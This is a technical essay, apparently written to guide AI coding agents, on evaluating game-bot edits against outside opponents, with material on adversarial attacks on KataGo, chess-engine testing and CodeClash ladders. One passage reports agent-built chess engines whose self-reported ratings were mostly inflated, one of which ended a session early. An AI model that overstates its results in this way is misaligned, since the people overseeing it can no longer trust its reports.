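KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing itself and plays far better than any human. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent that beats KataGo after being trained solely to win against a frozen copy of it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo does not detect the danger to the group until it is too late. The attack works even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and used it to beat several top programs.

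*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacker is so weak that amateurs beat it. The results form a cycle among players of very different strengths, in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo. The spinning top's narrow tip describes only how the best strategies fare against one another, so a strong program can still lose to a weak opponent that targets a blind spot.

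Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The "search" column gives the number of search steps the defending program had per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the original attack, December 2023 version | 91% with a different trick | 512 |
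| The same, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same, with a different attacker | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Training protected the programs against attacks they had already faced. The adversarially trained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. However, new attackers often took little computing power to train. One that won 91% of its games used 6% of the computing power spent on training its target, and another that won 81% used less than 5%. More search helped the defender in some cases. With 4,096 search steps, it cut the second attacker's win rate to 4%.

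In the nine-round defence, each defender, with enough search, usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. By the usual standard, this chain of wins showed steady progress. The final defender still lost to new versions of the same basic attack, though a human player would find the differences minor.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the weakness, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore positions they all misjudge. The different type of network had the same problem, so the weakness isn't specific to one type. It could still come from a more general limitation of neural networks, and the study didn't include a strong program trained without self-play.

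The attackers could also run the defending program on any position as often as they liked, which most opponents can't do. A CodeClash opponent has only the logs of past games, but it can write a counter to what it sees there, so a bot with a consistent weakness is likely to lose more as the tournament goes on. On a ladder of fixed entries, like the archived bots in the Tsinghua benchmark, only the weaknesses that those entries already exploit will matter.

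### How much of a gain chess engines keep

Chess offers the best evidence that testing against the previous version can work for years. Stockfish's developers accept changes largely on the results of Fishtest matches against the current version. The Stockfish 16 announcement reports a gain of up to 50 Elo over version 15 and lists victories over other engines in the major computer competitions, including the TCEC season 24 final. If gains over earlier versions were mostly cyclic, Stockfish would not keep beating other engines.

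These victories don't show how much of the 50-point gain carried over to games against other engines. Stockfish 17.1 likewise gained up to 20 points over its predecessor, according to its announcement, which has no figure for other opponents.

The best available estimate is a rule of thumb from Graham Banks, who tests chess engines. In *Self testing vs Gauntlets*, he says that he expects about 70% of whatever gain an author reports from self-testing. In the earlier formula, the average loop sum would then be about 30% of the lead. A 35-point gain over the previous version would be worth about 25 points against others, giving a win rate of 53.5% instead of 55% against an opponent equal to the previous version.

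Banks gives no data, and some of the shrinkage may occur because tests tend to overestimate the gains from the edits that pass them. A new match between the two versions would remove that bias, and any remaining shrinkage would come from the change of opponents.

Evert's comment on Ares suggests one reason for such a loss, which is that other engines may already be able to counter the new feature. Engine programmer Marcel Vanthoor points out in the forum thread *Do You need more than 1000 games really?* that the new version also uses the same advantage over the old one in game after game.

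The thread also shows why good measurements are scarce. Its original poster played three matches of about 1,000 games between a development version of Stockfish and version 14, and measured gains of 25, 25 and 19 points. Each result has a standard error of about 5 points, even though about 80% of the games were draws, which lower the error. If 70% of a 25-point gain carries over to other engines, the loss is 7.5 points, about 1.5 times the standard error of a single match. Measuring the gain against outside engines takes about four times as many games for the same precision, so few hobbyists could play enough to tell whether 70% or all of it carries over.

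Some edits could also do harm even if the average is 70%. The developer of the engine Andscacs reported in CRoberson's thread that, over a month of testing every change against both the previous version and Stockfish, changes were often good against one and bad against the other. This may be real non-transitivity, but noise would produce the same pattern. Suppose a change is worth 3 Elo points against both opponents and each match has a standard error of 5 points. The two matches will then give results with opposite signs around 40% of the time. Without the number of games, the report is only weak evidence that the changes had opposite effects against the two opponents.

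If an edit's gain only shrinks by 30%, the agent should still keep the edit. The shrinkage matters when the agent forecasts its results or weighs a small gain against more complicated code. A reversal, as with opponent C, changes whether the agent should keep the edit. An average from chess is little help in estimating how often reversals happen in other games.

#### Why chess is a favourable case

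Several features of chess engines make reversals less likely.

In games where both players see everything and take turns, some fixed way of playing is in principle best against everyone. An engine for such a game looks for moves that hold up against the strongest reply, so it doesn't have to guess what a particular opponent will do. In BattleSnake, the players move at the same time, and in poker they can't see each other's cards, so the right choice depends more on the opponent's habits. A bot can then gain a lot against its predecessor by exploiting habits that no other opponent has.

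Differences in style matter less among the strongest engines. A bot that an agent wrote in a few rounds is usually much weaker, so style can matter more in its games.

Many Stockfish changes are small edits that make the search faster or the evaluation more accurate, which helps against any opponent. But the large additions in early CodeClash rounds can change a bot's whole strategy, as the move from defence to growth did.

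Fishtest's openings force both versions to play positions they might never have chosen. If an arena always starts from the same position, two related bots may explore only a small part of the game.

Stockfish regularly plays other engines in public competitions, and version 16's evaluation network was trained partly on data from a rival engine, Leela Chess Zero. Its development has therefore not depended only on its own earlier versions.

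Go shares the first two of these features, and KataGo still had a serious blind spot. These features make an edit's gains more likely to carry over to ordinary opponents, but they don't protect the bot from an opponent designed to beat it.

The agent can also look at the edit itself to judge whether it will help against other opponents. An edit that lets the bot find the same move in half the time should help against nearly all of them. A rule the agent wrote after watching the old version lose in a particular way deserves more suspicion, especially if it relies on the opponent repeating a mistake. For example, if the old version always turns left when it meets another snake, a rule that waits on the left can win many games against it but none against a snake that turns right.

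## Confirming on outside opponents and deciding whether to keep the edit

The nature of an edit may suggest whether its gain will carry over, but only games against outside bots can confirm it. The agent needs a *pool* for these games, which is a set of opponents that represents the competition.

### Building the pool

Past versions of the bot are already available as test opponents. The previous version, one from about ten edits ago and the original are usually enough to show whether the bot now loses to opponents it used to beat. These versions will rarely appear in the actual competition, so a loss to one of them should be treated as a warning and left out of the average.

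The agent can also write bots with different styles, such as one that attacks immediately, one that only defends and one that expands as fast as it can. These bots can be crude, since a short program that attacks from the first turn might have exposed the flaw in the edit that traded defence for growth.

Programs written by other people are the most valuable opponents because they are less likely to share the agent's blind spots. Many programming games have public archives of such programs. Yang and colleagues collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. AAArena, the Tsinghua benchmark published in October 2026, has 1,920 for its 12 games.

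Other agents' bots are another source of outside opponents. *CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) runs tournaments in which agents revise programs for gomoku, poker, chess and bridge. It scores each version by its average win rate against all other versions from every agent and round. A bot can't score well just by countering the latest champion, but the average includes successive versions of the same bot, which may be nearly identical. AAArena's pools have a similar problem because some entrants submitted several related programs.

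Before any testing, the agent should randomly reserve about a third of the outside programs in each style for the final test. A script should run the games against them and report only the average result, because an agent that watches the replays will start writing code to beat those particular opponents.

### Weighting the opponents and dividing the games

The agent should weight each opponent by the share of the field that opponent represents. Past rounds or a public leaderboard can show how common each style is. Without that information, the agent can weight the styles equally and divide each style's weight among its bots, so that three near-copies count as one. It should then check whether other plausible weights change the decision to keep the edit. If they do, the decision depends on a guess about the field that more games can't settle.

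When an arena decides each round by 1,000 games, the agent should convert each win rate into a chance of winning the round before averaging, because only win-rate changes near 50% affect that chance much.

The result depends on luck in the games and on which opponents happen to be in the pool. Suppose both versions play N games in total, spread evenly over K opponents, with win rates near 50%. If the edit's true effect varies between opponents with standard deviation τ, then

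standard error of the average change ≈ √(τ²/K + 1/(2N))

The table assumes that τ is 6 percentage points.

| Opponents | Games per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 1.1 points |

Playing 20 games against each of 50 opponents gives a better answer than playing 2,000 against each of five, and it takes a tenth as many games. With a fixed number of games, the agent should therefore play as many different opponents as it can.

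The exception is a ladder of fixed entries, where the pool is the whole field and the τ term disappears. It is then best to give each opponent games in proportion to its weight times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the bot's win rate against it. In practice, the tester can divide the games by weight and play fewer against opponents the bot nearly always beats or loses to.

To calculate the error from real results, the agent can treat each opponent's change in win rate as one measurement. If style s has weight w_s and K_s opponents, whose changes have standard deviation v_s, then

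standard error = √(Σ w_s² × v_s² / K_s)

The edited bot and the earlier version should play each opponent on the same maps and from the same seats, which usually reduces noise in the comparison.

### Studying a few opponents and judging on all of them

Twenty games are too few to show why a bot loses to a particular opponent. AAArena therefore has a separate budget of 128 small matches that return replays, alongside the 16 full evaluations that rate the bot against the whole pool.

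The bot's rating is the value at which its expected score against the pool, whose ratings are fixed, equals its actual score. Yang, Liu and colleagues add one imaginary draw against an opponent of average strength so that even a bot that wins every game gets a finite rating. An agent can do the same with its own pool.

The *Dorado* run that climbed from rank 41 to rank 2 shows how the budgets work together. The agent was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and the pool had 323 programs. The table lists the evaluations that set a new best.

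| Full evaluation | Elo | Rank | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1782 | 36 | Keep mining, and attack only a weakened base |
| 4 | 1801 | 35 | Defend with all heroes against a serious threat |
| 6 | 1803 | 35 | Start that full defence in more situations |
| 8 | 1863 | 29 | Spread heroes over the mines |
| 9 | 1978 | 18 | Penalise shared mines more heavily |
| 10 | 2040 | 14 | Track when each mine is open |
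| 11 | 2188 | 3 | Spend upgrades on two core heroes |
| 16 | 2210 | 2 | Counterattack with one hero, only after sustained aggression |

The small matches in *Dorado* cover both roles. If the full evaluations do too, each has 646 games and a standard error of at least 14 Elo points, so the difference between two evaluations has a standard error of at least 19. The gains from the eighth evaluation to the eleventh are far too large to be luck. The step from 1801 to 1803 is no evidence of improvement, and the last step, from rank 3 to rank 2, is weak evidence.

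The agent undid two revisions that had left the bot at ranks 46 and 43, below where it started, although both ideas sound reasonable.

#### Which opponents to study

Yang, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents for the small matches, again with GLM-5.3. The agent either chose freely, climbed a ladder from rank 30, drew opponents at random, or played only the top four. Playing only the top four gave the lowest rating in all three games tested. The ladder gave the highest rating in two games, and free choice gave the highest in the third.

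A likely reason is that a weak bot loses to the top programs whatever it changes, so the agent can't learn from the results which changes help. But the evidence is limited, because even if all four methods were equally good, one of them would come last in all three games about once in 16 tries. Repeat runs also vary a lot. Two of the paper's experiments, with apparently identical settings, give ratings of 2097 and 2704 for the game *Pacman*, so the ladder's 31-point lead over free choice there is too small to count as evidence.

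Replays also seem to help the agent. When it saw only whether it had won each small match, its final rating was lower in all three games, by 67 to 526 points.

#### The best of sixteen evaluations

AAArena scores a run by its highest rating, which is sensible for a competition but overstates the bot's strength. If all 16 versions were equally strong, the highest rating would be about 24 points too high on average in *Dorado* and about 65 in *Pacman*, which has only 44 opponents, again assuming two games per opponent. Runs also stop as soon as they reach rank 1, so a lucky evaluation can end one. When Yang, Liu and colleagues tripled the budget in four games, the scores could only stay the same or rise. Two stayed the same, and two rose by 50 and 140 points.

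The ratings also come from the same opponents the agent used for feedback, and Yang, Liu and colleagues note that such ratings don't measure play against unseen opponents. An agent that selects a version this way should play it again on new seeds and against its held-out opponents, then record the result.

### Chess engines that agents rated themselves

A pool can also mislead an agent about how strong its bot is. Of 34 chess engines, 15 came with the agents' own rating scripts. Acher and Jézéquel found that 11 of those 15 ratings were inflated and the other four were within 150 Elo points of the outside measurement.

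Their detailed tables don't quite support this. Two of the four accurate engines have no such script, and two engines with scripts had self-ratings more than 200 points too low. Still, of the 23 engines with both a self-rating and an outside measurement, 20 had self-ratings that were too high, 15 of them by more than 200 points.

Acher and Jézéquel blame the inflated ratings on too few games, as well as the mislabelled Stockfish settings and short thinking times. Too few games can't explain the bias alone, because a small sample makes a rating noisy in both directions. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the agents' own procedures for 11 engines, over 953 games, nine results were within 150 points of the original claim. Yet for the seven engines with a usable comparison, the repeated ratings averaged 348 points above the outside measurement, so more games under the same conditions would not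 have corrected the bias.

One engine written in C scored 35% against Stockfish set to 2,000 Elo but 70% against Stockfish set to 2,200. Acher and Jézéquel conclude that more games could not fix a rating scale that produces such reversals. They may be right, but each score comes from about 20 games, and among so many comparisons a reversal this large could be luck.

The agents that built two of the four accurate engines, one written in Rust and the other in the proof language Rocq, had played at least 100 games at each of several Stockfish levels. This probably helped but doesn't fully explain the engines' accuracy. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the tests, the Rocq engine came out 141 points above the outside measurement and the Rust engine 366 above. The Rust agent's original claim was closer partly because the agent had deliberately reported a cautious figure.

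The Rust agent also spread its games poorly. It played 300 at each of four levels and scored 80%, 45%, 19% and 7.5%. Acher and Jézéquel consider the first and last matches largely wasted. But an 80% score is as informative as a 20% one under the standard error formula, so only the last match was a poor use of games. Playing every game at the second level would have given the same precision with about 760 games instead of 1,200.

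An inflated rating does the most harm when the agent is deciding whether to stop. One session ended after four prompts because the agent reported a rating between 1,670 and 1,972, but the engine's real strength was about 1,400.

Acher and Jézéquel then ran another session on the C engine, with the same model and starting code, but replaced the Stockfish ladder with two opponents of measured strength. The engine's rating rose from 1,415 to 1,798 for about $30. This is a single case, and no comparison session had the same extra time with the old ladder, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The agent concluded from 14 games against each opponent that the engine had hardly improved.

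### CodeClash's ladder of human programs

The human-written programs that Yang and colleagues collected for CodeClash provide another outside test. The researchers arranged them into two ladders, ranking the programs in each by playing every pair against each other. An agent starts with the weakest program's code, plays each opponent for seven rounds and edits its code between rounds. If it does well enough, it moves up to the next opponent and keeps its code. None of the 2025 models finished either ladder, even in the best of five runs.

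It is harder to say how close they came. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-5 mini's results, 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble and 260 out of 264 in Core War, as the best, which implies that higher numbers are better. They also say that the ladder broadly agrees with the main leaderboard, but under that interpretation it doesn't, since GPT-5 mini has the lowest Core War rating of the four models listed. If rank 1 is the strongest program, the order fits the leaderboard much better, but GPT-5 mini would have stopped almost at the bottom of the ladder.

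The paper also gives two different rules for moving up. In the main text, the agent must win a majority of the seven rounds, including the last. In the appendix, it must win at least three rounds (more than ⌊7/3⌋), again including the last. The appendix describes this rule as stricter than a majority, but it is looser. If every round were a coin toss, an agent would pass 33% of the time under the first rule and 45% under the second. Comparing a new result with these scores requires checking which rule the code applies.

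Most runs ended because the agent lost the last round, not because it won too few rounds overall. Some of those losses were probably bad luck, but a late edit that weakened the bot would have the same effect. An agent with a winning version should therefore be cautious about changing it before a deciding round.

An agent can rank its own pool of opponents in a ladder, from weakest to strongest, to find the level at which its bot starts losing. But a bot climbing the ladder doesn't replay opponents it has already beaten, so an edited version that beats opponent 40 may lose to opponent 12 without anyone noticing. The finished bot should play every opponent on the ladder again.

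### Opponents that change between rounds

In CodeClash, the opponent's next version may not exist yet when the agent runs its tests, but the last version is a reasonable stand-in. In two-player Core War, the winner changed between consecutive rounds only 18% of the time, which suggests the balance between two bots usually shifts slowly.

The agent can't see the opponent's code, but it can try to reconstruct it from the logs. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 75 bots from CodeClash tournaments. An agent watched a hidden bot play, could write opponents to provoke informative behaviour, and then submitted a program meant to make the same moves. A score of 0% meant the program matched the hidden bot's moves no better than a simple starter bot did, and 100% meant it matched them exactly. Twelve models scored between 34% and 72%.

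Watching opponents play was almost as good as using special opponents to provoke responses, which is encouraging for an agent that has only logs. The special opponents helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but two of the four models gained almost nothing on average.

Rahmani and colleagues then measured how much knowing an opponent's code helps a model beat it. Five models wrote bots to beat 20 of the hidden bots over five rounds, given either no information about the opponent's code, a reconstruction of it, or the true code. For every model, the reconstruction raised the average win rate, and the true code raised it further.

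The models that did worst without information gained most from it. Part of this pattern comes from how the gain is measured, because an unlucky score without information makes the gain look larger, and a model that already wins most of its games has little room to improve. But Rahmani and colleagues also found that stronger models worked out good counters in the later rounds without it.

In CodeClash, Yang and colleagues got mixed results when they let three models read each other's code from the previous round of Core War. GPT-5's round win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 1.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 5.5. All three had the same access, so a gain for one had to be roughly matched by losses for the others. GPT-5 opened the opponent's code in only 13% of rounds, compared with 99% for Claude, so reading the code more often did not bring more wins.

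The bots in *RevengeBench* never changed in response to the agent, but a real opponent may. A reconstruction should therefore have a large weight in the pool, perhaps half, with bots of other styles sharing the rest. Before using the reconstruction, the agent should test its own last official version against it. If that version won 43% of 1,000 official games but wins 70% against the reconstruction, the reconstruction is missing something important.

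The agent can also act as the opponent. It reads its new bot's code, spends a fixed number of turns writing a program to beat it, and then does the same for the old version. If the new version is much easier to beat, an opponent with access to the logs may find the same weakness. The results depend partly on luck, so only a large difference should count.

### One edit from the first check to the decision

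Suppose an agent has a snake bot and adds a rule that cuts off shorter snakes near a wall. The arena ranks bots by their win rate over all games, and no games are drawn. From a public archive of 36 snakes, the agent puts 24 in its pool and reserves 12 for the final test. (All results in this example are invented.) It writes down these rules before the first game:

| Match with the previous version | Average change against the pool | Decision |
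|---|---|---|
| Pass | Above zero | Run the final test |
| Pass | Zero or below | Undo the edit |
| Fail | At least 1.645 standard errors above zero | Test further by running the final test |
| Fail | Anything less | Undo the edit |

The agent will keep the edit only if the average change in the final test is also above zero.

In a solo check, the agent runs the rule on 20 saved positions. In one, the snake tries to cut off an opponent of equal length, and the head-on collision would kill both. The agent fixes this, runs the bot through a whole game, confirms that its slowest move is within the time limit, and freezes the code.

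The agent runs 620 games between the new version and the previous one, and the new version passes if it wins at least 331. It wins 350, or 56.5%. According to the logs, the new rule triggered in about a third of the games.

**Pool.** Both versions play 100 games against each of the 24 snakes.

| Style | Share of field | Snakes in pool | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks food | 40% | 10 | 61% | 67% |
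| Controls space | 35% | 8 | 50% | 54% |
| Attacks | 25% | 6 | 46% | 44% |
| Weighted average | | | 53.4% | 56.7% |

The average rises by 3.3 percentage points. The changes within each style have a standard deviation of 9 points, so the average has a standard error of 1.8 points. The edit goes on to the final test.

In the final test, both versions play 200 games on new seeds against each of the 12 held-out snakes. The edited version's average is 1.9 points higher, with a standard error of about 2.2. This is weak evidence by itself, but it is the third result in the edit's favour, so the agent keeps the edit. It should record the gain as 1.9 points, give or take 2.2, not 3.3.

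The whole procedure takes 10,220 games, or about 85 minutes on four cores at two seconds a game. An edit that does nothing has about a 1% chance of passing all three tests. Among edits that pass the first match, the procedure keeps about 87% of those that truly gain 3 points against the field and fewer than 1% of those that lose 3 points.

#### When the edit beats the old version but loses to the pool

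Suppose the match goes just as well, but the results against the pool differ. The win rate rises from 61% to 64% against food seekers, stays at 50% against snakes that control space, and falls from 46% to 26% against attackers. The weighted average falls by 3.8 points, about twice its standard error.

The agent should undo the edit, and more games against the old version should not change that decision. If the replays show that the snake exposes its head when it stretches out to block an opponent, the agent could limit the rule to positions where no opponent can reach the snake's head in the next two moves. That is a new edit, so it starts again from the solo check. The held-out snakes remain a fair test for it because they have not played yet.

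#### When the edit fails against the old version but beats the pool

Suppose instead that the edit teaches the snake to escape from attackers. The old version never attacks, so the new one wins only 312 of 620 games against it. In the pool, the snake's win rate rises from 46% to 62% against attackers and doesn't change against the others, so the weighted average rises by 4 points.

The required rise here is at least 3.0 points because the edit is getting a second chance after failing the match. The edit passes and goes to the final test. This second route raises the chance of keeping a useless edit from about 1% to just under 4%, which is acceptable because it can find improvements that a match against the old version can't reveal. If the agent knows beforehand that the old version never creates the relevant situation, it can skip the match and start with the pool.

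Even a clear loss to the old version would not rule out the edit, since the field contains few copies of that version. The agent should still read the replays to see whether the old version exploits a weakness that other opponents could exploit too.

#### When games are slow or edits are many

If each game takes ten minutes, the full procedure would take more than two weeks. The agent can still play one pair of games per version against each of the 24 snakes, which takes about four hours. The standard error is then about 10 points, so this would detect only a very large drop in performance.

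An agent that tests many edits should also use its held-out opponents sparingly, because every decision based on them makes them a little less independent. It can provisionally accept edits that pass the pool test and run the final test after every five or ten, comparing the current bot with the last version that passed. If the current bot fails, the agent goes back to that version and tests the provisional edits again in smaller groups.
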